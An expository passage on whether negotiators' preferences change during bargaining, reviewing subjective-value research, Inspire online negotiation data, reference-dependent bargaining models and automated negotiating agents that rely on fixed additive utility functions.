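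Suppose the tenant offers €450 for the flat with an elevator, and the landlord accepts before she has finished explaining. The lease scores 90 under her utility function, compared with 60 for his advertised terms. Yet she goes home annoyed, because his quick acceptance makes her suspect that he would have taken €430. She would still refuse to exchange her lease for one at €470.

So the experiment is strong evidence that satisfaction depends on more than the terms, but only weak evidence that people value the terms less. Curhan and colleagues point out that drawing negotiators' attention to their aspirations can help them get better deals while leaving them less pleased with those deals. A researcher who measured preference by satisfaction would conclude that these negotiators preferred the worse deals, even though almost none of them would have chosen a worse deal.

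### What negotiators value besides the terms

The tenant's annoyance still matters to her, and Curhan and colleagues' Subjective Value Inventory is a questionnaire that measures feelings of this kind. By "subjective value" they mean the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation, as opposed to the price or the delivery date. Its four factors are feelings about the outcome, the self, the process and the relationship with the other side.

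In the first study, 103 people, including students, members of the public and union or management negotiators, recalled two recent negotiations and listed what had been important to them. Half mentioned no objective terms. The other half rated such terms no more important, on average, than the rest of their list.

The researchers sorted the answers into twenty categories and printed two examples of each on cards. Fifteen professionals from a negotiation centre at Harvard, including professors and mediation trainers, then grouped similar cards into piles. The researchers measured how different the professionals considered two ideas by counting how often the cards ended up in different piles. Statistical analysis of these distances produced the four factors. The process and relationship factors were close enough to form a larger group, which the researchers called rapport.

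Finally, they drafted more than sixty questions and used the answers of 141 students to choose the best sixteen, four for each factor. One is about whether the negotiator lost face, and another is about whether the other side listened to her concerns. The same four-factor structure fitted the answers of a separate group of 272 students reasonably well.

To see whether the answers predicted anything, the researchers had 104 business students negotiate the sale of recycling equipment, with each term worth points. Students who had earned more points were somewhat happier with their outcome, but the correlation was only 0.25. Their points were not significantly related to how they felt about themselves, the process or the relationship.

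Weeks later, the students rated their previous counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that would count toward their grades. Those who had reported higher subjective value were keener to work with the same person again (a standardized coefficient of 0.42), while the points they had earned made almost no difference (0.05). This does not prove that the feelings caused the ratings. A counterpart who listens well and behaves fairly leaves people feeling good and is also likely to be a useful teammate, so students could have given the same ratings by judging the other person's abilities.

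In a later study of real job offers, Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff (2009) reported that people who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their work a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of the offer did not predict these outcomes. Elfenbein and Curhan argue in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* (2012) that negotiators should therefore pay attention to how both sides feel. However, feeling good about the negotiation may not have caused the later satisfaction, since a cheerful person might report liking both the negotiation and the job, and a good employer might be pleasant at both stages.

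### Whether a utility function can include how the deal was reached

People say they care about these feelings, even if the feelings predict nothing, and a ranking of leases cannot include them. On Monday the tenant can say how much she likes a flat with an elevator at €480, but not how she will feel about signing that lease on Friday. Even if the final terms are the same, her feelings will depend on whether the landlord spends the week answering her questions or calling her a liar.

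A defender of fixed utility functions can reply that the ranking left something out. If the tenant cares about how the landlord treats her, her utility function should cover the treatment as well as the terms. In the simplest version,

$$U(\omega,h)=u(\omega)+s(h)$$

where ω is the lease, h is the history of the negotiation, u is her original score for the lease and s is what she gains or loses by signing after that history. Both u and s can stay fixed while h changes.

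Suppose a lease is worth 25 points less to her if the landlord has called her a liar. The flat with an elevator at €480 then falls from 60 to 35, below the 40 she gives her outside option, so she turns it down. She would still take the bare flat at €430, which falls from 70 to 45. She has refused a lease she would have signed on Monday, but her preferences have not changed. The angry buyer who refuses to pay $24 million for the pharmaceutical plant could be following the same kind of rule.

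This version has the advantage of still being testable. The history adds or subtracts the same amount for every lease she might sign with this landlord, so an elevator must be worth €40 a month to her however he has behaved. Gimpel's attachment effect would contradict this, because the landlord's offers would change how much she values the elevator itself. The seller who gambles over expenses but not over profits also contradicts it, if h records only what the other side has done and not how her table was drawn up.

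Some ordinary feelings about fairness do not fit a model of fixed preferences either. A tenant who has caught the landlord lying may resent every extra euro she pays him and prefer to do without the elevator. If the value of each term could depend in any way on the history of the negotiation, the model could accommodate this resentment, but also almost any other behaviour. Attachment to an elevator, for example, would count as a fixed preference for elevators that have been offered five times. The tenant would also need to state her preferences for every possible course of the negotiation before it began.

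A negotiator may be able to state some of her preferences about how she is treated. Many people know, for example, that they would pay a little more to deal with someone honest. It is harder to know whether she can put a figure on treatment she has not yet experienced. Research on the Subjective Value Inventory does not settle this, because Curhan and colleagues asked people what had mattered in negotiations that were already over, when they knew how they had been treated and how it had felt.

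## What records of online negotiations show

If people's trade-offs change while they bargain, the preferences they state at the start should fit their behaviour less well by the end. Inspire, a negotiation system that has run on the web since 1996, has recorded the stated preferences and bargaining behaviour of thousands of people. Its users state their preferences, bargain with a stranger, and then learn whether another contract would have been better for both sides, judged by their stated preferences.

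### From stated preferences to a proposed improvement

Most of the published results come from one exercise, in which Cypress Cycles buys bicycle parts from Itex Manufacturing. As Vetschera (2006) explains in *Preference Structures of Negotiators and Negotiation Outcomes*, the two sides negotiate the price, the delivery time, the payment terms and how many defective parts entitle the buyer to a refund. There are 180 possible contracts. The instructions tell the buyer to seek a low price and quick delivery, and the seller to seek the opposite, but each user decides how much each issue matters instead of being given a payoff table.

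Each user first rates the importance of the four issues and then scores the options for each. The program shows her some complete contracts with scores calculated from her answers, she corrects any that look wrong, and the program adjusts her ratings to fit, producing an additive utility function. The pair then have three weeks to exchange offers and messages, and the program scores every offer for them. According to Nastase (2006), in *Concession Curve Analysis for Inspire Negotiations*, the transcripts preserve all of this, along with anything the pair propose after they have agreed.

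After a pair agrees on a contract, the program checks whether another contract would be a Pareto improvement. If so, their agreement is "inefficient", and the program shows them up to five efficient contracts and prompts them to continue negotiating. Their original agreement stands unless both accept a different one.

Vetschera's averages show where such improvements come from. On a 100-point scale, getting the best delivery time instead of the worst was worth 23 points to buyers and 17 to sellers. For payment terms, the figures were 18 and 23. Suppose a pair have agreed on delivery in 60 days and payment 60 days after that. If they switch to delivery in 20 days and immediate payment, the average buyer gains 23 points and loses 18, a net gain of 5, while the average seller gains 23 and loses 17, a net gain of 6.

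### How many people declined

In *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, Cray and Kersten (1999) examined 528 people who reached an agreement on Inspire between December 1996 and September 1998. Of these, 318 (60.2 percent) had an inefficient agreement, and only 66 of the 318 (20.8 percent) chose to continue negotiating.

Gimpel describes the 20.8 percent as the share who would accept an improvement, and suggests that the others refused because their preferences had changed. But the 66 people who make up that 20.8 percent had only agreed to look for an improvement, and 39.4 percent of them did not select an efficient contract. The 40 who did were about one in eight of those who could have. Kersten and Mallory's *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (1998) had earlier found that 18 percent wished to continue, but it covers much of the same period on the same system, so it is not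 an independent confirmation.

Gimpel also cites a 2004 working paper in which Vetschera found that about 25 percent of negotiators behaved inconsistently with the utility functions they had entered. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many people with fixed preferences would fail the same test because they filled in the form badly.

Vetschera's 2006 article reports more favourable evidence about the preferences users entered. In 2,250 negotiations, users who gave an issue more weight tended to get better terms on it. Buyers who gave price ten more points tended to pay about 5 cents less, on prices that could range from $3.47 to $4.37. The two sides' utility functions together explained between 24 and 32 percent of the variation in the final terms. Although most of the variation was unexplained, this result would be surprising if the numbers people entered had meant nothing to them.

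Users could re-enter their preferences at any time, and Vetschera used only the last version. If a buyer raised the weight on delivery after the seller had offered to deliver quickly, the weight would be a result of the offer rather than a cause of it. However, 77 percent of users entered their preferences only once, so such changes probably don't account for the whole relationship.

### Getting preferences wrong on the form

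Some users' entries may never have described what they wanted. Vetschera found that 24 percent of sellers and 11 percent of buyers entered price ratings that conflicted with their instructions. Some sellers, for example, rated lower prices higher. These users also got worse prices. Other things being equal, a seller whose ratings were completely reversed got about 20 cents less than one whose ratings followed the instructions. Vetschera concludes that these users misunderstood the exercise but correctly recorded what they were trying to achieve. That is reasonable, but carelessness could also explain both the wrong ratings and the worse prices.

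Researchers can measure errors more directly by giving people a set of preferences to enter. Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) report that Inspire users relied on mental shortcuts (heuristics) when they built their scoring systems. In two experiments on Inspire, students acted as agents for a musician negotiating with a broadcasting company over concerts, songs, royalties and a signing bonus. They read a description of the musician's priorities, accompanied by circles in one experiment and bars in the other. Bigger circles and taller bars represented higher priorities.

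The agents had to rank the issues and the options within each issue, which made five rankings in all. About 22 percent got all five right, whether they saw circles or bars, and about 7 percent got none right. They had the most trouble ranking the issues by importance, which 34.5 percent did correctly with circles and 28 percent with bars. This is partly because the musician cared equally about two of the issues, so an agent who gave one of them a single extra point had made a mistake. But even when researchers allowed differences of up to five points between those two issues, 46 percent of the agents who saw circles still ranked the issues incorrectly.

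Agents who had ranked the issues wrongly overrated their final deals. They scored them at 80.8 points on average, but the deals were worth about 75 or 76 under the musician's actual preferences, depending on how one reads the circles. The difference is about as large as the gains in the bicycle example, so errors of this size could easily turn a supposed improvement into a loss.

Suppose the buyer entered 23 points for quick delivery, but it was really worth only 15 to her. The proposed contract would then cost her 3 points instead of gaining her 5, and she would be right to refuse it even if her preferences had never changed. The program also makes such cases more likely by searching all 180 contracts for ones with high scores, since a contract may score well only because of an error in the entries. (Anyone who picks the best of many uncertain estimates has this problem.)

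The error rates for assigned preferences may not apply to people who enter their own, because a buyer who knows what she wants doesn't have to interpret someone else's circles. In the bicycle exercise, however, the buyer has to decide how important delivery is to a fictional company, and nobody can check her answer.

### Other reasons to keep an inefficient deal

The simplest explanation for many refusals is that people were tired of negotiating. They were not going to receive any bicycle parts, so a few more points may not have seemed worth another round of messages. Kersten and Mallory suggest that someone who felt pressured into taking part may consider her job done once she has a deal. Cray and Kersten found that people with more time left before the deadline were not significantly more likely to continue, but people with time to spare may still not have wanted to spend it on an exercise.

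Of the 66 people who continued, 26 failed to select an efficient contract, and their own weariness does not explain this. They may have disliked the proposals, but they also needed the consent of the other side, who may have been too tired to agree to an improvement.

Cray and Kersten also found that people who continued had sent more offers than people who did not. This counts only slightly against Gimpel. If being offered something makes people attached to it, a long exchange might make them less likely to continue, because it gives them more time to become attached. But attachment should depend on which terms the other side offered, not just on how many offers there were. An enthusiastic user is also likely both to send more offers and to want to continue. Cray and Kersten suggest either that exchanging offers builds momentum or that people who had a hard time reaching agreement were less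 satisfied with it.

Gimpel mentions another possibility, that people defend a deal because they don't want to admit they could have done better. A buyer who is only embarrassed still prefers the better contract and would take it if she could do so without embarrassment. But if she has persuaded herself that slow delivery is fine, as dissonance theory predicts, then making the deal, rather than the other side's offers, has changed her preferences.

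People may also care about things the form didn't ask about. Kersten and Mallory describe a woman who wants to be compassionate. When an analyst asks about her priorities before a negotiation, compassion doesn't come up, because she has nobody yet to be compassionate towards. It becomes important when she meets the other side, and she settles for less than her earlier answers imply. This would be a discovered preference, since she was compassionate all along. Kersten and Mallory also discuss fairness and distrust of computers, which may resurface when a program proposes a new contract after a difficult negotiation.

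Such explanations can account for almost any refusal, as can a utility function that may depend in any way on how the talks went. Cray and Kersten's data allow a limited test of whether personal feelings about the other side drove the decision. People who thought their opponent was friendly were no more likely to continue than people who didn't, so the data don't support that explanation. But the negotiators were anonymous and never met, so such feelings may have been weaker than usual.

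Distrust of the scores also seems an unlikely explanation. About 65 percent of those who declined said the utility scores were extremely or very useful, compared with 60 percent of those who continued, and the difference was not significant. However, people can find their scores useful without noticing that the scores are wrong.

### What a better record would contain

In all these cases, the existing records show a low score for the deal, a higher score for the proposed contract, and a refusal. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to measure people's preferences again after they reach a deal but before they see any proposals.

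A second measurement would differ somewhat from the first even if users' preferences had not changed, so the experiment would need a comparison group. Half the users could enter their preferences twice before bargaining, and the other half once before and once after. If the second group's answers changed more, especially if people put more weight on whatever the other side had been offering, errors on the form would not explain the difference.

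The researcher could then offer each user a contract that was better for both sides, according to their latest answers. The other side would already have agreed, so the user could put the contract into effect by clicking a button. Ideally, the contract would determine how much money the user received. Users who had declined to reopen the talks but accepted this offer probably wanted to avoid the effort of negotiating. Those who still refused might be defending their deal or responding to something the form had left out. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could give some users a deal that someone else had negotiated, which they would have no need to defend.

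Vetschera counted 7,375 sets of preferences from 5,143 users in Inspire's existing transcripts. About a third of the repeat entries came within ten minutes of the previous one, which suggests that users were correcting mistakes, but 42 percent came at least a week later. A researcher could compare these later entries with the offers users had received since their previous entries. The comparison would lack a control group, and some users may have revised their entries because they understood the exercise better.

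As in the student loan experiment, asking people for their preferences may affect how they bargain. *Estimating negotiator performance without preference information* (2005) gives this as one reason researchers often cannot elicit utility functions in studies of negotiation software. A buyer who has just scored every option, and who sees a score beside every offer, may stick to her original priorities more than she otherwise would. In that case, Inspire's records would understate how much preferences change in ordinary negotiations.

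### Millions of offers on eBay

Records from real markets cover negotiations over real goods, unlike experiments that use fictional bicycle parts. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020) studied more than 25 million eBay listings on which buyers could offer less than the asking price. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. In longer ones, people tended to answer concessions with concessions, and they favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones.

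With that many listings, the patterns are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the buyers were spending their own money. But the data contain only what people offered and accepted, with no independent measure of what an item was worth to them. A buyer who starts at $60 and eventually pays $75 may have been willing to pay $75 from the start. Like the condominium experiments, these negotiations were mostly about price, so they reveal little about trade-offs between terms.

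## Formal models in which past offers change preferences

Economists also study bargaining with mathematical models, in which they specify what each of two parties wants and work out how the parties would behave if both understood the situation. Most models keep preferences fixed, but in a few, offers change what the parties want. These models can show how people would bargain if offers changed their preferences, but not whether this happens in real negotiations.

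These models draw on work by Tversky and Kahneman, who in 1991 extended their idea of reference points from gambles to choices between options with several features. Gimpel points out that they examined the effects of a reference point in detail but not its origin. He proposes that in a negotiation it comes from the other side's offers, one issue at a time.

### Counting losses issue by issue

In a simple formula for such preferences, the value of a lease x to a tenant whose reference point is another lease r is

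$$v(x\mid r)=u(x)-(L-1)\sum_{j}\max\{0,\;u_j(r)-u_j(x)\}$$

where u is her original utility function and u_j is the part of the score that comes from issue j. The sum adds up the points by which x falls short of r, ignoring any issue on which x is as good or better. L is the number of times a loss counts compared with an equal gain. Since u already counts each loss once, the formula subtracts it another L − 1 times. If L = 1, the reference point has no effect, and she has the fixed function again.

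*Loss Aversion and Bargaining* (Shalev, 1997) cites Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of 2.25 for L, which comes from choices involving money, so L = 2 is reasonable for an example. Suppose the landlord first offers the flat with an elevator and no balcony for €500, and the tenant comes to expect those terms. He then offers a balcony and no elevator for €480. Her alternative is a flat elsewhere with neither amenity for €475.

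| Lease | Original score | Score compared with the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| First offer: elevator, €500 | 40 | 40 |
| Second offer: balcony, €480 | 50 | 10 |
| Flat elsewhere: neither, €475 | 25 | −15 |

The second offer used to be better than the first by 10 points. Now she also counts its missing elevator as a loss, which takes off another 40 points, so the first offer is better by 30. The ranking reverses for any L above 1.25.

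She counts a loss because she compares the leases issue by issue. If the first offer had led her to expect a total of 40 points, rather than particular terms on each issue, the second would have exceeded her expectations and she would have counted no loss.

In Gimpel's two-issue example, a negotiator turns down an offer that she would originally have ranked above her own latest demand. The tenant could do the same. If she answers the first offer by asking for the elevator at €495, her demand scores 45, and she then refuses a lease that used to score 50. A tenant with fixed preferences might also make this seemingly irrational choice if the landlord's willingness to include a balcony persuaded her that he would concede more.

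The formula also rules out some trades that would have benefited both sides. Moving from a bare flat at €450 to one with an elevator at €475 originally raised the tenant's score from 50 to 65. But if she has come to expect a rent of €450, the extra €25 counts twice and the new lease scores only 40. She will now pay at most €20 more for the elevator, down from €40. The elevator costs the landlord €10, so they can still trade, but over a narrower range of rents.

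Gimpel also allows reference points to move only part of the way to the latest offer. If the tenant has come only halfway to expecting an elevator, its absence counts as an extra loss of 20 points instead of 40, and the second offer is worth 30. She still prefers the first offer, but less strongly.

### Whether walking away also feels like a loss

Suppose the first offer is no longer available, and the tenant must choose between the second offer and the flat elsewhere. If she judges only the landlord's offers against her reference point, the second offer is worth 10 to her and the other flat keeps its original score of 25. She therefore rejects the second offer, even though she once valued it twice as highly as the other flat.

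However, the other flat doesn't have an elevator either. If she has become attached to having one, she should miss it there too, and the flat elsewhere falls to −15. She then accepts the second offer, as she would have with fixed preferences, because both leases lose 40 points and the gap between them is still 25 points.

The offers, the tenant's tastes and the size of L are the same in both versions. They differ only in whether the modeller lets the reference point affect the outside option, and this choice determines whether the negotiation fails.

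Applying the reference point to everything doesn't always restore the original choice. If the flat elsewhere had an elevator and cost €515, its original score would also be 25, but it would be worse than the first offer only in costing €15 more. Its value would drop to 10, the same as the second offer's, and with L slightly above 2 she would leave. An attachment to one term affects whether she walks away when the outside option provides that term and the landlord's offer doesn't.

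The consistent version seems better if the tenant has really come to want an elevator. The other version suits a tenant who resents this landlord for withdrawing the offer of one, since she would not resent another landlord. Gimpel's internet experiment does not help choose between the versions, because his students could not walk away.

### Agreement without delay

Most game-theoretic models of changing preferences cover only a single issue. Two parties divide a fixed amount, such as €100, and each wants as much of it as possible. These models are usually variations on one that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which the parties take turns making offers, both lose from delay, and each knows what the other wants.

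Let the cost of waiting be 10 percent a round, so that €100 next round is worth €90 now. If the proposer keeps a share x, the other party gets 1 − x. By refusing, the other party could become the proposer and keep x one round later, which is worth 0.9x today. An offer that is just good enough to accept therefore satisfies

$$1-x=0.9x$$

and x is about 0.526. The first proposer offers €47.40, and the other side accepts immediately. The threat of delay affects how they divide the money, but the delay never happens.

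This immediate agreement is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party could do better by changing its strategy at any point in the talks. But it describes many real negotiations poorly, because the parties start far apart and move slowly. *Reference Dependence in Bargaining Models* (Keskin, 2022) gives this failure of the classical models as a reason to try assumptions from behavioural economics.

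### Why a generous offer can be expensive

In *Bargaining with reference dependent preferences*, a 2003 working paper, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel assume that offers raise expectations. In their model, as Keskin describes it, the parties alternate offers, but there is some chance that talks break down and a new phase of bargaining begins. Each party's reference point r in the new phase depends on its old one and on the largest offer it received in the phase that failed. Each party values a share x at x − r, so the model has no loss aversion, and one euro above the reference point counts as much as one euro below it.

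Compte and Jehiel find an equilibrium in which the parties concede gradually and reach agreement late. The delay can still be wasteful even if the parties lose less by waiting one more round.

A much simpler calculation shows how an offer can cost the person who makes it. Suppose that after talks break down, the parties divide €100 by first giving each side what it has come to expect and then splitting the rest equally. If neither expects anything, each gets €50. If the landlord offered the tenant €40 before the breakdown and she now expects it, she gets €40 plus half of the remaining €60, or €70 in all, and he gets €30. Each euro he offers costs him 50 cents if the talks fail, so he would have kept €45 if he had offered only €10.

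This calculation assumes that no agreement is worth zero to the tenant, whatever she expects. If she instead felt the lack of a deal as a loss of the expected €40, her expectation would lower the value of a deal and of no deal by the same amount. It would give her no reason to hold out for more, and the two parties would split the money equally.

*Bargaining with history-dependent preferences* (Li, 2007) makes the harsher assumption that each party would rather have no agreement than one that leaves it worse off than if it had accepted an earlier offer. The comparison accounts for delay. If a payment loses 10% of its value with each round of waiting, a tenant who refuses €40 in one round will want at least 40/0.9 = €44.44 in the next, and about €49.38 in the round after that.

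Such a tenant can gain by refusing even a very generous offer. Suppose the landlord opens by offering her €80. If she refuses, she will accept no less than €88.89 in the second round and €98.77 in the third. In the second round she offers him €1.30. If he refuses, he will want at least €1.44 in the third round. Their demands would then add up to more than €100, so the two could never agree. So he takes the €1.30 and she keeps €98.70, which is worth about €88.80 to her in the first round, more than the €80 she refused.

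To get her agreement at once, he would have to offer more than €90, because only then would a refusal commit her to demanding more than the whole €100 next time. He does better to start with a small offer.

A more even split becomes possible once both sides have turned down substantial offers. Suppose the landlord has refused enough that he won't take less than €40 this round. He can settle by offering the tenant €51. If she refuses, she will want €56.67 in the next round and he will want €44.44, which together are more than they have to divide. So she accepts, and he keeps €49. Reaching this point takes time, because each side has to raise the other's minimum by making offers, and neither wants to raise it too fast.

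Li shows that there is essentially one equilibrium path, along which the parties make gradual concessions. They take longer to agree when they are more patient. In the 2004 version of the paper, Li shows that the share of the deal's value lost to delay approaches half as patience becomes perfect. If the deal loses 1 percent of its remaining value each round, losing half takes about 69 rounds. At 0.1 percent a round, it takes nearly 700.

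The final division approaches the one that John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. When the parties are alike, this is an equal split. Two such people would argue until half the money was gone and then share the rest equally. If they could agree in advance to split the full amount equally on the first day, each would get twice as much.

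Li's negotiators change their minds only about deals that fall below the minimum set by earlier offers. A tenant who has turned down €40 still prefers €60 to €50 in the next round. But she would rather have no deal than €35 or €30, and in Keskin's account of the model she finds those two equally bad. To an observer, her reservation value would seem to have risen, even though her outside option had stayed the same. Gimpel points out that neither this result nor Compte and Jehiel's extends easily to negotiations over several issues, where offers might change how she trades off rent against an elevator.

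### Having something to lose

Shalev's model, published in 2002, leads to a different conclusion about high expectations because his negotiators do feel a failure to agree as a loss. He gives each party a loss-aversion coefficient λ, equal to L − 1. If a party's share, or its outcome when talks fail, is below its reference point, he subtracts a further λ times the shortfall from its value. He then applies Nash's solution to the resulting values.

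Suppose the tenant counts losses twice, the landlord counts them once, and they get nothing if they fail to divide €100. If she expects €40, having no agreement feels to her like −40. For shares x of at least €40, Nash's product is

$$(x+40)(100-x)$$

which falls as x rises. For smaller shares, her gain over no agreement is 2x, and the product 2x(100 − x) rises until x reaches 40. The solution is therefore €40, exactly what she expected. The same calculation for other expectations gives these results:

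| What the tenant expects | What she gets |
|---|---|
| €0 | €50 |
| €20 | €40 |
| €33.33 | €33.33 |
| €40 | €40 |
| €50 | €50 |
| €80 | €50 |

Any expectation from €33.33 to €50 fulfils itself. Shalev calls such a reference point self-supporting. If the landlord can influence what she expects, perhaps by seeming confident, he will want her to expect €33.33. Raising her expectations above that level would give her more, and so would lowering them further, because she would have less to lose if they failed to agree. Shalev calls the point stable because the other side can't gain by changing it. When two parties with loss-aversion factors L₁ and L₂ divide a fixed amount, the stable share of the first is

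$$\frac{L_2}{L_1+L_2}$$

so a person who is more loss averse than her counterpart gets less than half. She gives way because a breakdown would cost her something she has already begun to count on.

If an early offer sets the tenant's expectations, the landlord in this example does best by making her expect a third of the money rather than nothing. But in the simplified version of Compte and Jehiel's model, anything he led her to expect would have cost him money. As with the flat elsewhere, the result depends on whether the reference point also applies when they reach no agreement.

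In Shalev's model of alternating offers, the reference point is what the deal was worth one round earlier, not a past offer. He considers using the highest offer a party has received, and says that accepting less than one has already refused would surely feel like a loss, but he found that version extremely difficult to solve. In the model he uses, loss aversion works like impatience. If delay shrinks the deal by 10 percent a round, a party with L = 2 behaves as if it shrank by 20 percent. As the shrinkage per round gets smaller, the model leads to the same division as his stable point.

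He also considers people who bargain over the same thing repeatedly. Each party's expectations depend on what it got last time and on the other party's influence, which fades with experience. Outcomes and reference points converge to the stable ones unless the parties use strategies that are never better than some alternative. Someone who observed only the later rounds would see each party's preferences stay the same, though bargaining had partly determined its expectations.

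*Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion* (Driesen, Perea ý Monsuwé and Peters, 2009) returns to the version that Shalev had set aside. Each negotiator's reference point is the highest offer they have turned down, and they weigh losses from it more heavily than gains. But the model has an equilibrium in which the first offer is accepted, so nobody turns down an offer and the reference points never move. As in Shalev's model, loss aversion is a disadvantage.

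Preferences that respond to offers therefore don't always cause delay. But Driesen and colleagues show only that their equilibrium is unique among those that share certain features with Rubinstein's, including immediate agreement, so their result doesn't rule out slower equilibria. *Bargaining, reference points, and limited influence* (2020) assumes that offers affect expectations for only a limited number of rounds, and finds one equilibrium with immediate agreement and another with delay. According to Keskin, the delay occurs only if offers lose their influence and the parties arrive with some expectations.

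How reference points change after a failed round can also affect whether negotiators reach agreement. In *Repeated bargaining with reference dependent preferences* (Hyndman, 2011), negotiators, like Li's, prefer an impasse to getting less than their reference points. If reference points stay the same after a disagreement, disagreements don't occur in equilibrium, although the reference points still affect who gets what. But a party may have a reason to let a round fail if the failure lowers expectations.

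Reference points may also come from something other than offers. *Reference points in sequential bargaining* (2023) compares negotiators who measure losses from their outside options with negotiators who measure them from what they contributed to the amount being divided. In the first case, loss aversion does not change Rubinstein's result about outside options. In the second, people who contributed more should get more, but the paper's laboratory experiment did not confirm this for the people responding to offers.

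### Delay between people whose preferences stay the same

Once an economist specifies how offers move the reference point, these models make definite predictions, which answers the old objection that theories of changing preferences can explain anything. Some of the predictions are surprising, such as Li's result that patience lengthens the delay. But economists have a lot of freedom in choosing the rule. Reference points can follow the highest offer, last round's value or one's own contribution, and they may or may not affect the outside option. Since these choices lead to different results, slow bargaining can't confirm the general idea that preferences change.

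Models with fixed preferences can also explain slow bargaining. In Rubinstein's model, each side knows what the other wants, which is seldom true of a landlord and a tenant. *Strategic delay in bargaining* describes a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and signal the strength of their position by waiting before they make an offer. If a month's delay costs 1 percent of the gains from a deal, a buyer who expects to gain €1,000 loses €10 by waiting, while a buyer who expects to gain €100 loses €1. The buyer with more to gain concedes sooner, so a long wait is believable evidence that a buyer has little to gain. The buyer and seller trade whenever trade would benefit both, but only after a costly delay.

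Jack Fanning and Alexander Wolitzky's survey *Reputational Bargaining* describes another kind of model, in which some people always insist on a particular demand and a flexible negotiator can pretend to be one of them. Both sides may hold out for a while before one gives in. Li's tenant, who refuses anything worse than an earlier offer, could look just as stubborn. But the landlord's offers made her stubborn, whereas the stubborn people in the reputation models were that way before the talks began.

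Compte and Jehiel themselves showed in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (2004) that concessions can be gradual without anyone's preferences changing. In their model, a concession improves what the other side would get if it left the talks. For example, if an arbitrator tends to split the difference between the last two positions, a landlord who comes down by €40 also lowers the rent the arbitrator is likely to set. The landlord then has good reason to concede slowly, even if the tenant values every lease the same as before. Sadat's advisers at Camp David had a similar worry about making concessions.

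Other assumptions about people can also lead to delayed agreement. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018) showed that in Rubinstein's model a mild tendency to favour the present guarantees immediate agreement, while certain departures from this tendency allow late agreements after gradually increasing offers. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) derives delay from absentmindedness, which in game theory means losing track of where one is in a game.

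The models of changing preferences also assume considerable foresight. Li's landlord makes a low opening offer because he knows exactly how much a higher one would raise the tenant's minimum, and the tenant knows it too. Gimpel, however, set out to study an attachment that people form without noticing. If neither side notices it, a landlord has no reason to hold back. He may offer an elevator on the first day and only later discover how hard that offer is to withdraw. Changing preferences would then cause breakdowns after generous offers instead of the slow, careful concessions that Li predicts.

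Researchers cannot distinguish these theories by how long people take to agree. They could instead assign opening offers at random, tell participants so, and test whether those who rejected a higher offer later demand more. Participants would learn nothing about the other side from random offers, so theories based on private information would predict no difference. Models with a separate reference point for each issue also predict the pattern that Gimpel looked for among his students, in which offering an elevator raises the value people place on the elevator but not on a balcony. Models in which people divide a single amount make no prediction about this pattern.

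## Where negotiating software relies on a fixed utility function

An economist can write a rule for how a landlord's offers change a tenant's preferences, but a program that bargains for the tenant seldom includes one. It normally uses a single utility function at nearly every step, from judging the first offer to evaluating the final lease. If an elevator becomes more important to the tenant halfway through the negotiation, most of those steps can go wrong.

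The function is normally additive too. Fossey, Mailly and Moraitis use an additive function in *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation* and describe this as the usual choice in the literature. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) gives both the person and the robot an additive function. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues also add up each party's scores across issues.

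### From the profile to the final score

Researchers have entered negotiating programs in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) since 2010. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), each agent starts with its own utility function and reservation value and has to guess its opponent's. These are the latest rules, because ANAC (2026) had not published the 2027 rules by October.

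People who play against the programs also get a profile. In an example from ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation League Briefing*, price matters three times as much to the player as quantity, her ideal quantity is eight, and no deal is worth 7.1 points out of 100. The screen marks any offer worth less than that in red. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* for the 2026 human league says the interface offers charts and other tools "to encourage rational behavior". Like payoff tables in the laboratory, assigned profiles make the contest fairer, but the competition therefore can't test whether an agent copes with a principal whose preferences change.

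A real tenant has no such profile, so her agent has to estimate one from her answers to questions and then usually treats the estimate as fixed.

The agent also estimates what the landlord wants. Fossey and colleagues' program does this by counting. If the other side keeps an issue the same from one offer to the next, the program raises that issue's weight, and it gives a high score to any option the other side proposes often. The method assumes that people give way first on what matters least to them. It also counts early and late offers equally when it scores the options. If a tenant asked for a flat without an elevator in her first five offers and for one with an elevator in her next five, the landlord's program would score the two options equally, as if she didn't care either way.

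Next, the agent needs a threshold for accepting offers. Fossey and colleagues' program sets its target at time t, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, by the formula

$$U_{\text{target}}(t)=1-(1-U_{\min})\,t^{1/e}$$

where U_min is the lowest target and e controls how quickly the agent gives way. If rents can run from €400 to €530, the tenant's best possible lease scores 170 and her worst −30. Her outside option scores 40, which is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. With e = 1, her agent would hold out halfway through for 0.675, or 105 of her original points, and would later settle for less. Its demands change, but its ranking of the leases doesn't.

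The robot in *Personalized Affective Perception* adjusts its target in response to the other person's facial expressions. It tends to hold firm when they become more positive and concede when they become more negative. In a study with 66 people, a version that kept learning each person's expressions got better deals for itself than one with a fixed model of faces. Although the robot adapts its behavior during a negotiation, its score for each possible agreement stays the same.

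An outdated score can put an offer on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the landlord's last offer is the flat with an elevator and no balcony at €510. Under the tenant's original preferences it scores 30, so the agent leaves for the outside option, which has no elevator and scores 40. If the elevator is now worth €80 to the tenant instead of €40, the offer should score 70, and the agent has rejected a lease she wanted.

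The search for mutual gains depends even more on the utility function. Fossey and colleagues' program lists every offer that exactly meets its target and sends the one it predicts the other side will like best. With a target of 60 points, the tenant's agent would list the bare flat at €440, the flat with a balcony at €470, with an elevator at €480, and with both at €510. Suppose the elevator costs this landlord €60 a month and the balcony €45. He does best with the bare flat, so the agent proposes that. The tenant loses nothing if she is indifferent between the four leases. But once the elevator is worth €80 to her, the two leases that include it score 100, and the agent has given away 40 points.

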